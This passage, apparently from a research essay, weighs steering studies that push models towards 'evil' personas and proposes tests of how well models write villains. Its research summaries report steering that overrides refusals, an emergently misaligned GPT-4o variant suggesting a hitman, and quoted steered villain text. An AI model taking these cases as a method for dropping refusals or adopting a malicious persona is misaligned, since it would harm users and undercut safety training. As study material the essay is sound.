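Suppose two pairs in the toy model differ by $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. Each difference has a length of about 2.24, and their average, $(2, 0)$, has a length of 2, so $M \approx 1.1$. If the pairs differ by $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, the individual lengths are the same, but most of the difference cancels out in the average, which is only $(0.5, 0.5)$, so $M \approx 3.2$. In the study, the individual lengths were similar across datasets, while the amount of cancellation varied with how well the vectors steered.

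Averaging over a varied set of villains might partly cancel the differences between, say, a schemer and a brute, leaving mostly what they have in common.

### Incoherent text and stable benchmarks

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six personas, including evil, humorous and a defeatist "loser". Coherence fell steeply as they strengthened the steering. But for every persona except hallucination, scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test declined, but only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity didn't reliably predict the loss of coherence either.

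In one example, Qwen received a prompt to be funny and a question about how to recycle household items. Without steering, its answer scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. With steering, the answer digressed to Bruce Willis, *Back to the Future* and Tony Stark, and scored 91.2 for humour and 45.6 for coherence. Steering raised humour by about 3 points and lowered coherence by about 33.

The damage depends partly on where researchers steer the model. Izawa and colleagues traced the personas mainly to three attention heads in a single layer of each model. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Steering only these three heads did less harm than steering the residual stream.

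The comparison used the trait score each method could reach, averaged over coherence levels of 80 and above. For humour in Qwen, this average was 17.8 for the usual residual-stream method and 60.7 for steering the three heads. Steering the three heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models and steering towards and away from each persona. The exceptions included steering Llama towards the harmful personas.

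The usual steering method reached an evil score of only 14.3 in Qwen. The system prompt contained an instruction to be ethical, so steering had to overcome that as well as the model's training. Even so, when a study reports a much higher evil score, it's worth checking how coherent the text was.

Izawa and colleagues also prompted Qwen to adopt each persona, then switched off the heads that contributed most. The trait score dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. This is a version of the removal test described earlier, applied to an assistant's answers instead of fiction. The result suggests that prompts and steering work partly through the same components.

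They call the components "style modulation heads" because they seem to affect style much more than factual content. If that is right, an evil vector might make a character sound crueller without improving his plan. But steering the three heads towards harmful personas sometimes lowered MMLU scores and weakened instruction-following more than the usual method did. They take this as a sign that harmful answers involve more than style.

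Stable benchmarks can also be misleading about abilities that nobody tested. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. The procedure had three steps:

1. Choose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour.
2. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect among those that keep losses on three benchmarks within a limit.
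3. Fix both choices and test them on new questions.

With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks. Raj measured the behavioural effects by the probability of choosing one of two answers, and these effects carried over unevenly to free writing.

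### What an average evil score can hide

With the evil vector that Zeng and colleagues transferred to gpt-oss-20b, the model's average evil score reached 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4.

That is close to the largest standard deviation possible. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 61.6 vary most when every score is either 0 or 100, which gives

$$\sqrt{61.6 \times (100 - 61.6)} \approx 48.6.$$

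So most of the answers were probably either very evil or hardly evil at all. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes returned to its safety rules partway through. The average of 61.6 therefore reflects how often the model gave a malicious answer more than how evil a typical answer was. Switching between refusal and open malice doesn't show that the model can write a villain who hides his malice, such as a guardian who is pleasant at dinner.

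The figure is also the highest average among the settings they tried, so it is probably somewhat inflated. gpt-oss-20b was itself the judge. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the vector with random ones or with vectors built from shuffled labels, so part of the increase could come from disturbing the model in general, which could raise the score merely by weakening refusals.

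Of the 53 traits Bas and Novak tested, hyperbole was the most steerable in both models. The top five also included impoliteness and hallucination for Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy for gpt-oss-20b. Part of the ranking is explained by the fact that traits a model already shows by default have little room to rise on a 100-point scale. Still, anyone steering towards evil should check whether the text has become more malicious or just more exaggerated. Bas and Novak raise a similar concern that their judge may have scored caricatures higher than subtle portrayals.

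Villains also need more than one trait, and combining vectors is difficult. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at a time, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering each trait alone. All 40 failures combined two traits that the model showed little of by default, and most assistants would likewise show little malice or sarcasm by default. Zeng and colleagues used the maximum strength for both vectors, so traits might combine better at lower strengths. But Subbiah and colleagues, who tuned the strengths, also found that traits weakened as they added more vectors.

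### Would a different vector have worked as well?

A steering experiment needs to show that its result depends on the chosen direction. The basic control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If random vectors make the text as malicious as the evil vector does, the experiment has shown only that disturbing the model makes it misbehave.

A random vector can be too easy a control to beat, because it often has little effect on the output. Raj therefore also used vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real ones did. The real vectors changed the target behaviours much more than any of the controls. Together with the results of the controls used by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, this is good evidence that steering effects can be specific to a trait.

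But a vector that outperforms random ones isn't necessarily the only one that would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that it can't be. For small pushes, the change in the model's output is roughly proportional to the push:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of scores the model gives to every possible next token, and the matrix $J$ describes how those scores respond to small changes in the activations. Suppose some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

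$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same result as steering with $v$. If such a $v_0$ exists, any multiple of it will also do, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

Suppose the toy model's later layers used only the first of the two numbers. Then $(2, -1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 7)$ would all have the same effect, although they point in different directions. Nobody could tell from the generated text which of them was "the" evil direction.

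To test this in real models, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and measured the difference in trait scores with Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. Values below 0.2 count as negligible, and the average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

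The models' outputs differed more than these results suggest. The added vectors had a length of 1, which may be tiny compared with the steering vector. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added vectors as long as the steering vector, and these changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. Since these vectors affected the output, they aren't examples of $v_0$.

A second experiment compared steering vectors built in two different ways. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in very different directions but led to similar trait scores. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.54, so they were closer to opposite than to identical. It would be strange for such different vectors to make a text equally positive, so it may be that neither changed the sentiment score much.

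*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives a more practical example of several vectors having the same effect. It finds that ready-made vectors from a model playing various roles can reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector built specifically for that purpose.

An "evil" vector could make text more malicious by increasing hostility or contempt, or by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. Any of these would raise the evil score, even if the vector isn't the model's representation of villainy. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering is still effective, but they object to treating its success as proof of what the direction represents.

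### When steering does reveal a hidden skill

Steering can be strong evidence of a hidden ability if the researchers measure success at a task. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, gave a small base model, Qwen-1.8B, problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included one solved example that stated the answer without any working. The model followed this pattern and got only 11% of the problems right.

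Mack then trained 32 steering vectors on a single prompt. The training rewarded large changes in the model's later activations and did not use correct answers. Seven vectors made the model work through the problem step by step. One of these raised accuracy on problems with other numbers from 11% to 63%.

The vector was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain the answers. The model must have been able to do the sums already. But the prompt was partly responsible for the low starting score, because its solved example encouraged the model to skip its working. Asking for the working might have revealed the same ability without steering.

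An evil score would not support a similar conclusion, because a model can get a high one with a crude threat. To get 63% of these problems right, a model must usually be able to do the arithmetic.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, applied the same logic to harder mathematics. They paired base models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. The base model wrote the solution, and they intervened only where the two models disagreed about the next token. At those points, they identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, such as checking a result, and added a matching vector to the base model. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

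$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

Steering raised one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, it closed an average of 76% of the gap. In tests on two of these models, steering with random vectors of the same length made accuracy worse than no steering.

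Average recovery was much lower, at 11%, for models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions. Steering didn't help the two smallest of these models much, if at all. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones.

The base model did this with help from the reasoning model, which contributed to training the vectors and determined when to use them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors, so the low recovery after imitation doesn't prove that the base models lacked the skills. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that post-training always leaves a model's skills unchanged. Most assistants go through both kinds of training.

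Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider a step. A vector taken from a base model's activations made the reasoning version backtrack about as effectively as a vector from the reasoning model itself, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model had a usable direction but didn't use it for this behaviour. An assistant could likewise still have a direction for malice that its base model used to write villains, but no longer use it that way.

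Training can also put something new into a vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering vectors trained to improve reasoning matched fully fine-tuned models. At the last layer, such a vector mainly makes solutions more likely to open with words such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answer with those words recovered about three quarters of the improvement. A vector for evil might have an equally simple effect, such as making the first line a threat. Researchers could check by writing that first line themselves and letting the unsteered model continue.

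Readers can mark parts of a villain scene right or wrong, even though the scene has no single correct answer. Suppose the brief says that a guardian has spent £4,000 of his ward's £10,000, has told her that all of it is in bonds, and is now asked three questions by a lawyer. Readers could count the scenes in which he never contradicts his earlier lies or reveals the missing money. If an evil vector raised the share of successful scenes from 20% to 60% while random vectors did not, the model would have shown a skill that it hadn't been using, because the vector contains neither the sums nor the lies. A higher evil score on the same scenes could just mean that the guardian had started threatening the lawyer.

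## Telling a caricature from a character

Steering along a single "evil" direction tends to produce exaggerated villains who resemble one another. The method makes this likely because the vector is an average over many examples and pushes the model the same way at every token.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that two numbers describe a character. The first measures how much harm he intends and the second how well he hides it, with negative values for open displays. A schemer is at $(2, 3)$, a brute is at $(2, -3)$, and harmless characters average $(0, 0)$. The persona vector is then

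$$v = \frac{(2, 3) + (2, -3)}{2} - (0, 0) = (2, 0).$$

The direction keeps the two villains' shared intent to harm but loses how each of them goes about it. Steering a harmless character with $\alpha = 1$ moves him to $(2, 0)$, which is 3 units from both villains. With $\alpha = 2$ he reaches $(4, 0)$, about 3.6 units from both. Increasing $\alpha$ makes him more malicious without making him more of a schemer or a brute.

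Averaging alone would give a bland villain, so the loudness probably comes from the examples. *Persona Matters* includes a typical extraction instruction, which tells the model that its responses should "demonstrate evil intentions". The definition of evil that Izawa and colleagues use requires malicious intent "in all their actions". The filter on trait scores then favours loud answers too, because an answer that hides its malice well may score below 50, and researchers discard it. If nine brutes and one schemer survive the filter, the average becomes

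$$\frac{9\,(2, -3) + (2, 3)}{10} = (2, -2.4),$$

and steering now pushes the character towards showing his malice as well as having it.

There is some direct evidence that averaging dilutes directions. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), prompt pairs whose directions differed from the rest weakened the vector, and the text became incoherent before the concept was fully expressed. The remedy was to average only the largest group of pairs whose directions had cosine similarities above 0.7. At the same layer and strength, the new vector won 67% of comparisons with the ordinary one, and coherence was 3.8 points higher on average. For villains, though, this remedy could improve the portrayal of brutes while leaving out schemers. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) instead sorts activations into clusters, such as different kinds of harmful content or tone, and adapts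 the steering to the input, which could keep schemers and brutes distinct.

A prompt can also restore what averaging removed. If the prompt has already moved the model to $(0, 3)$, a secretive character who means no harm, adding $(2, 0)$ gives exactly the schemer. Another option is to combine vectors, for example malice with patience and charm. *PERSONA*, a framework that adds and subtracts trait directions, reports personality control comparable to fine-tuning. But a villain has to show different traits at different times, and a fixed mixture applies all of them all the time.

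Characters also involve far more than two numbers. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break four personas played by Gemma-3-4B into features: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They steered with each feature that passed their filters and sorted the features by effect. Some changed the tone, such as making it more childlike or gritty, while others introduced a subject, such as animals or heavy machinery. They found only 5 tone features and 2 subject features at layer 9 but 36 and 42 at layer 22, and one direction can't set all of these independently.

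### A poisoner at dinner

In an invented scene, Marta has forged her company's accounts. Her business partner, Felix, has found out and plans to tell the bank in the morning. She has invited him to dinner and poisoned a bottle of wine. The table shows five moments from the scene, first as a competent writer might handle them and then as they might turn out under a constant push towards malice.

| Moment | Written character | Constant push |
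|---|---|---|
| Felix arrives late | "Your hands are frozen. Come and sit by the fire." | "You will regret keeping me waiting." |
| Marta pours the wine | She fills his glass from the old bottle and her own from the decanter. | With a cruel smile, she pours the deadly wine. |
| Felix says his doctor has told him not to drink | "Then don't. It's only the last of your father's burgundy." | "Drink it, you pathetic fool." |
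| Marta thinks about the morning | By noon the bank would be sending her flowers. | She longs to hear him scream. |
| Felix drinks | She asks whether his daughter passed her exams. | She laughs and tells him he has an hour to live. |

At the door, any hint of malice could ruin Marta's plan, because Felix might leave. Pouring the wine is the most malicious act in the scene, but the sentence describing it contains no hostile words, and the reader has to notice that there are two bottles. When Felix declines, she seems to give in but makes him feel he is slighting his father. Her motive can show in her private thought. Once he has drunk the wine, she talks about his daughter because she needs him to stay calm and not call a doctor.

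Suppose the right amounts of push at these five moments are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. The constant push with the smallest squared error is their average, 1. It adds malice to all three moments when she is talking to Felix and too little to the other two. Even a perfectly timed push wouldn't supply the trick with the two bottles, which the model has to work out from the situation.

This argument describes a tendency and isn't a theorem, because the layers after the steered one can make the effect of a constant push depend on context. Suppose that a later layer computes

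$$\text{malice in the text} = \max(0,\; m - c),$$

where $m$ is the malice in the activations and $c$ is a signal that the character has to keep up appearances. Let $c$ be 3 when Marta speaks to Felix and 0 when she is thinking. A push that sets $m$ to 2 everywhere produces no malice in her speech and 2 in her thoughts, which is what the scene needs. A push that sets $m$ to 5 produces 2 in her speech and 5 in her thoughts, and Felix leaves. If real models work at all like this, gentle steering could preserve concealment and strong steering would destroy it.

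Gilg and colleagues found a real example, a preference direction that made an evil persona more evil but not the assistant. The persona's average evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1.02, the bottom of the scale.

### Letting the push vary

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and tried to imitate the effect. They took an answer the model had written when instructed to show a trait, ran it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. It was often largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait.

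They then replaced the constant push with one that depends on the activations at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the push resembles the prompt's push. The table gives trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each steering method tuned to match the coherence of prompting.

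| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained varying push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained varying push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The fairest test of context sensitivity compares two trained pushes at one layer, one constant and one that varies with context. The varying push closed 28%, 54% and 53% of the gap to prompting that the constant push left in the three models. But a constant push at all layers did about as well as a varying one and beat prompting in two of the models, so a push can produce a high trait score without varying.

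Later layers seem to be part of the reason. When the researchers steered at a single layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers, the steered activations moved closer to the prompted ones, and the effect of steering began to be strong or weak on the same tokens as the effect of the prompt.

These are only trait scores, so they don't show whether a varying push would improve Marta. Results on a benchmark of formatting instructions are a reason for caution. Prompting beat every steering method on two of four models, by about 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, for some of these instructions, a single direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect even with varying strength. A plan with two bottles and a reluctant guest is probably at least as hard to reduce to one direction.

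### What steered villains look like

Moskvoretskii and colleagues published samples of steered text with their scores. In one opening, a person discovers a flaw in a system. In the steered continuation, he can't resist the chance to "wreak havoc on the entire world", and he can gain absolute power by pressing a button. The judge gave this 90.1 for evil and 87.9 for coherence. The portrayal is thin because the man wants power for no particular reason, nobody is in his way, and all he plans to do is press the button.

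Another opening is about what Alex would do to get revenge on someone who had hurt him deeply. This gives Alex a motive, but the continuation drops it and makes him a psychopath with "no conscience" who tortures and kills for fun. This sample scored even higher, at 94.8 for evil and 88.7 for coherence.

A third sample is better. Alex's friend Peter has seen confidential files open on a colleague's laptop, and Alex tells him to log in as the colleague, since nobody will ever know. The wrongdoing is small and specific, and Alex at least cares about not getting caught, although both men talk in exclamations. A much less coherent sample opens with the question of how Alex would advise someone to influence people without their knowledge, and he answers, "Kill them."

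For contrast, the paper includes a short villain story written from a prompt without steering. A woman scrolls through her trusting friend's saved passwords and considers altering the friend's accounts, spreading rumours or stealing her identity. She has a victim, a secret and a choice of methods, although "a sly smile" makes it obvious that she is the villain. However, the prompt asked for plain language and no drama, which may explain much of the difference from the steered output.

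The steered samples are again short, selected passages, and they open in the format the study uses for base models. If base models wrote them, safety training can't be why these villains are crude.

In a longer example, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B an evil persona and asked it what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, the model refused to play the part and recommended empathy and personal growth. When steered along the preference direction, it opened with a slow exhale and a quiet chuckle, praised "a betrayal delivered with style" and called the screams the best part. Steering removed the refusal and produced a stage villain. Because the direction was for preference, not evil, the theatrical manner probably came from how the model represented the persona.

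### A theatrical voice without any villain

Steering that has nothing to do with malice can also make a model theatrical. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, including bards, ghosts and pirates, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean over all the roles from the activations of the default assistant. The resulting direction points towards the assistant and away from the other roles. Because it relies on an average over so many roles, it is an extreme case of the averaging problem.

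The test used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. With a moderate push away from the assistant, the models took on these roles more fully. When asked to be a debugger, Qwen 3 32B introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B shifted to a mystical, poetic voice, and Qwen did so under the most extreme push.

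The samples from Gemma show how uniform that voice is. Its judge described itself as "forged in the fires of the Legal Forge". Its facilitator, statistician and generalist all used the word "tapestry", and its psychologist and generalist both talked about a symphony. These are selected answers to questions such as "Who are you?", but they come from professions that ought to sound very different.

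The traits closest to the default assistant include calm and methodical in Gemma, meticulous in Qwen, and strategic and patient in Llama, and Marta needs all of them. If an evil vector points partly away from the assistant, as seems likely, it would replace the qualities that make a schemer effective with drama.

Danilov and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They identified features that separate the detached assistant from a model immersed in role-play or storytelling, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. This state sometimes appeared in ordinary conversations when a user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant then behaved in bizarre, theatrical ways. So part of what looks like an evil character in steered text may just be a model that has stopped acting as an assistant.

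### When words and plans come apart

A steered character may also sound different without acting differently. Sun and Zhang tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026). They built vectors for altruism and forgiveness, steered the model at strengths between −5 and 5, and compared a judge's rating of the model's answers with its choices.

The altruism vector did change some of the model's choices as well as its language. In the Dictator Game, the model receives \$100 and decides how much to give to another player. Its average gift rose from \$15 without steering to \$55 at strength 3.

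In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player \$100 and decides how much to pay back. Steering toward altruism at strength 5 tripled its altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%. Oddly, steering away from altruism beyond strength −2 led the model to offer more money in two of the games.

The gap between ratings and choices was widest for forgiveness. As the steering strength increased, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, while the model's choices in several games became less so. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much of \$100 to invest with a partner who kept everything last time. The strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent only around \$30. A small first payment is arguably a sensible way to forgive someone, in which case the amount sent is a worse measure of forgiveness than the rating. The study also covers only one small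 model and no dark traits, and the same judge model both rated the answers and extracted the choices. Still, it shows that a rating of how a text sounds can rise while the plan in the text stays the same or changes in the opposite direction.

Sun and Zhang also built separate vectors for others' expected behaviour. These shifted the model's predictions about the other player more than the vectors for its own behaviour did. Marta's plan depends on predicting what Felix will do when she mentions his father. A vector built from malicious answers could make her nastier without improving that prediction.

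### Does the caricature come from the method?

In online discussions of persona vectors, some people argue that the "evil" vector captures people play-acting villains. People who do real harm mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with more self-justification. A model told to be evil in everything it says may therefore draw on text in which someone is playing an exaggerated villain.

This is plausible, and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o gives it some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concludes that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. Among jailbreak prompts, those that tried to give the assistant a new character activated it most. But quotations from morally questionable characters also activate it, and some of those characters may be well written, so the finding links malice to characters without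 showing that they are caricatures.

If the vector does capture play-acting, we would expect steering with it to produce a caricature, so a caricature is poor evidence that the model has lost the ability to write villains. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes models that researchers have steered or fine-tuned to be evil as closer to a cartoon villain than to a realistic malicious agent. It contrasts them with models trained to take on a malicious character, and gives an example of each answering a user who is unhappy with her husband. A version of GPT-4o that became malicious after narrow fine-tuning suggests hiring a hitman. The character-trained Llama 3.1 8B expresses sympathy, then asks what feels suffocating about the marriage and whether anything justifies continuing it.

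Llama's answer includes concealment and a strategy, even though Llama is a much smaller model, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's answer was so crude. But this is a single pair of examples, and the paper calls the evidence anecdotal. The extra training may also have taught Llama the subtlety rather than revealed an ability it already had.

Models also write caricatures without steering. Claude Opus 4.1 turned Maeve and Erawan into a shouting match when given an ordinary prompt, and models prompted with four different dark traits gave much the same answers for each. So when a steered model writes a crude villain, its ability to write villains may be intact or damaged, or it may never have had that ability.

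### Signs a reader can check

Readers can look for caricature in the text itself, preferably without knowing which passages came from a steered model. These signs follow from the skills that a written villain needs:

- The villain describes himself as evil, or the narrator does, and nobody could say what he wants. The Alex with "no conscience" is an example.
- The other characters would have to be fools. If Marta threatens Felix at the door and he sits down to eat anyway, the writer has sacrificed him to make her look dangerous.
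- The harm gets in the way of the goal. Killing people is a poor way to influence them without their knowledge.
- He behaves the same with his victim, with his accomplice and alone.
- An obstacle changes nothing. When Felix refuses the wine, a character has to find another approach, while a caricature repeats the threat more loudly.
- Little remains after a reader crosses out the sly smiles, chuckles and cruel adjectives. Marta's scene survives this because the two bottles are still on the table.
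- With the names hidden, his lines would fit any other villain.

Loudness isn't on the list because a violent, impulsive man like Begbie ought to be loud, and a quiet villain can still be a stock figure if he only murmurs threats over brandy. A comic villain may be a caricature on purpose, so readers need to see the brief before they count any of these signs against the model.

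## Testing the range of villains directly

The signs of caricature help a reader judge a single passage. To find out whether a model still has the range it had before post-training, researchers need to collect many passages from several versions of the model and have readers judge them without knowing which version wrote each one.

### What to compare the assistant with

Testing only the finished assistant can't show whether it retained the ability to write villains, because that depends on how well the base model wrote them. If the assistant writes five excellent villains, it has the ability, but the base model may have been better. If the five are poor, post-training may not be the cause, since the base model's may have been just as poor. Moral RolePlay has this limit because Yi and colleagues tested only post-trained models.

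The base model is therefore the essential comparison. Researchers should also test the checkpoint after each stage of post-training, because the stage that narrows the range most varies between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how widely a model's choices spread as it writes stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

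Most developers don't release these intermediate checkpoints, so the full test is only possible on open families such as OLMo. Outsiders can show that a closed model can write a range of villains, but not that it kept this range from an earlier stage of training.

Human-written scenes show what score is realistic. If readers can tell human authors' villains apart only 65% of the time, a model that scores 62% is doing nearly as well as the human authors. The writers should produce new scenes from the same briefs as the models, because a model may have memorised published scenes and readers may recognise them.

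### Giving every model the same opening

A base model continues text, while an assistant is trained to respond to instructions inside a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Researchers therefore often prompt each model in its own format. For example, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) gives the OLMo-2-7B base model the raw prompt and puts the same prompt in the chat templates of the post-trained versions.

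The prompt format can bias a comparison between a base model and an assistant in either direction. A base model given "Write a scene about a poisoner" may continue with a list of other writing exercises, which makes it look less capable than it is. A chat template can make an assistant's range look narrower than it is, since *The Price of Format* (2025) found that these templates significantly reduce the variety of tuned models' output.

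Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured how large the bias can be. They gave four OLMo 32B checkpoints the first 40% to 90% of human-written short stories and had each checkpoint write five continuations. The base model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction in a chat template. As a control, they ran the base model again with the same instruction in plain text before the story.

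For stories from *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone cut the base model's variation in style from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The finished assistant was at 0.37, so about seven eighths of the apparent drop occurred without any change to the parameters. For two other collections of stories, the instruction made almost no difference, so researchers can't apply a standard correction and need to run the control each time.

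A villain test could use the following procedure:

1. Write an opening of about 300 words that sets up the situation and the villain's secret, and stop before he speaks. Otherwise the model can copy a voice that a human has already invented.
2. Have every model continue the opening as raw text.
3. Repeat this with a plain-text instruction before the opening, and again with the chat template for the post-trained models.
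4. Compare the models within each format, then compare each model's results in the format that suits it best.

Comparing the models in the same format isolates what training changed. But an intact ability is defined under each model's most favourable conditions, so comparing the models in their best formats fits that definition better. If an assistant does badly on raw text but matches the base model when given a template, it still has the ability.

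The test also needs a minimum story length. The base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 6.2 sentences, compared with about 42 for the finished assistant and 55 for the human authors, and six sentences are rarely enough for a villain to complete a deception.

The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, also affects variety. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Trying several temperatures for each model would be fairer, but a high temperature may not restore lost variety. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. They raised the temperature of the post-trained models until the next-token predictions were at least as spread out as the base model's. The post-trained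 models' numbers were still less evenly distributed, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

### Four tasks that a caricature fails

One task should have the villain deceive another character, as Marta deceives Felix. Two groups of readers can score the scene. The first group sees only what the victim sees and hears, and rates how suspicious the villain seems. The second reads the whole scene, including the villain's thoughts, and explains what the villain is doing. The deception is well written if the first group suspects nothing and the second understands the plan. Readers in the first group will suspect a sneering poisoner at once, and those in the second will have nothing to explain if the villain is so bland that he has no plan.

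A second task puts five villains with different motives in one scene. Suppose the five trustees of a museum all want to dismiss Ines, the curator:

- One will earn a commission on a sale that she is blocking.
- One has hated her since she corrected him in public.
- One believes that her exhibitions are corrupting the town.
- One enjoys watching her plead.
- One forged a document years ago and fears that she will find it.

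Each of the five trustees makes one speech, and none can admit his reason. They share a job, a goal and a need for a respectable pretext, so readers have to tell them apart by what they press Ines about and what they avoid, which is impossible if all five just call her a pathetic fool. The trustee who forged the document might steer the meeting away from the archive, while the one who enjoys her distress might keep asking her to explain herself.

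A third task is to write a letter in which the villain defends what he has done to someone whose respect he wants. Readers judge whether a person could believe the defence and whether it fits his actions. A caricature can say little in his own defence except that he loves evil, and a model trained to moralise may make the villain apologise. But an assistant might argue well for almost any position, so success in this task wouldn't show that it can also write a good liar.

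In the longest task, the model writes one villain over perhaps twelve chapters. The researchers keep a list of what he has told each character and what each of them knows. Halfway through, they introduce an obstacle, such as a witness who returns from abroad. Readers count contradictions and accidental disclosures, and judge whether he changes his plan for a reason that follows from his motive. This takes a lot of reading, so researchers may have time for only a few arcs per model and should treat the results as less certain.

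### What readers should measure

Expert readers should compare scenes written from the same brief and rate specific skills, without knowing who wrote them. The choice of readers can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human excerpts with excerpts that models wrote from prompts. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers judged the AI excerpts better written. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality, scoring 0.41 against 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was still only moderate, so several experts should rate each scene.

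Experts may also react to features of AI prose that have little to do with villains. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when models worked from prompts, and suggests that clichés and overly ornamental language helped them tell the two apart. A model could therefore get low marks for a well-constructed villain because of its prose style. Asking experts separately about the villain's motive, concealment and consistency makes this easier to spot than asking for one quality rating.

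Asking readers which scene they prefer would be even worse. When West and Potts had people judge poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Readers might likewise prefer the most agreeable villain.

Researchers can measure range by showing readers one speech from the museum scene, with the names removed, and asking which of the five reasons lies behind it. Readers who guess at random would be right 20% of the time. The researchers should report the accuracy for each villain as well as the average. An average of 28% could mean that readers identify the cruel trustee every time and each of the others only 10% of the time, since $(100 + 4 \times 10)/5 = 28$. This could happen if all five villains sound cruel and readers nearly always answer "cruelty".

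High accuracy is evidence of range only if the experts also rate the villains as well written, because readers could easily tell apart five trustees who have exaggerated accents or who state their reasons outright. The experts could describe how the villains differ using categories such as those in *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which include whether a character changes during the story and whether his behaviour is consistent.

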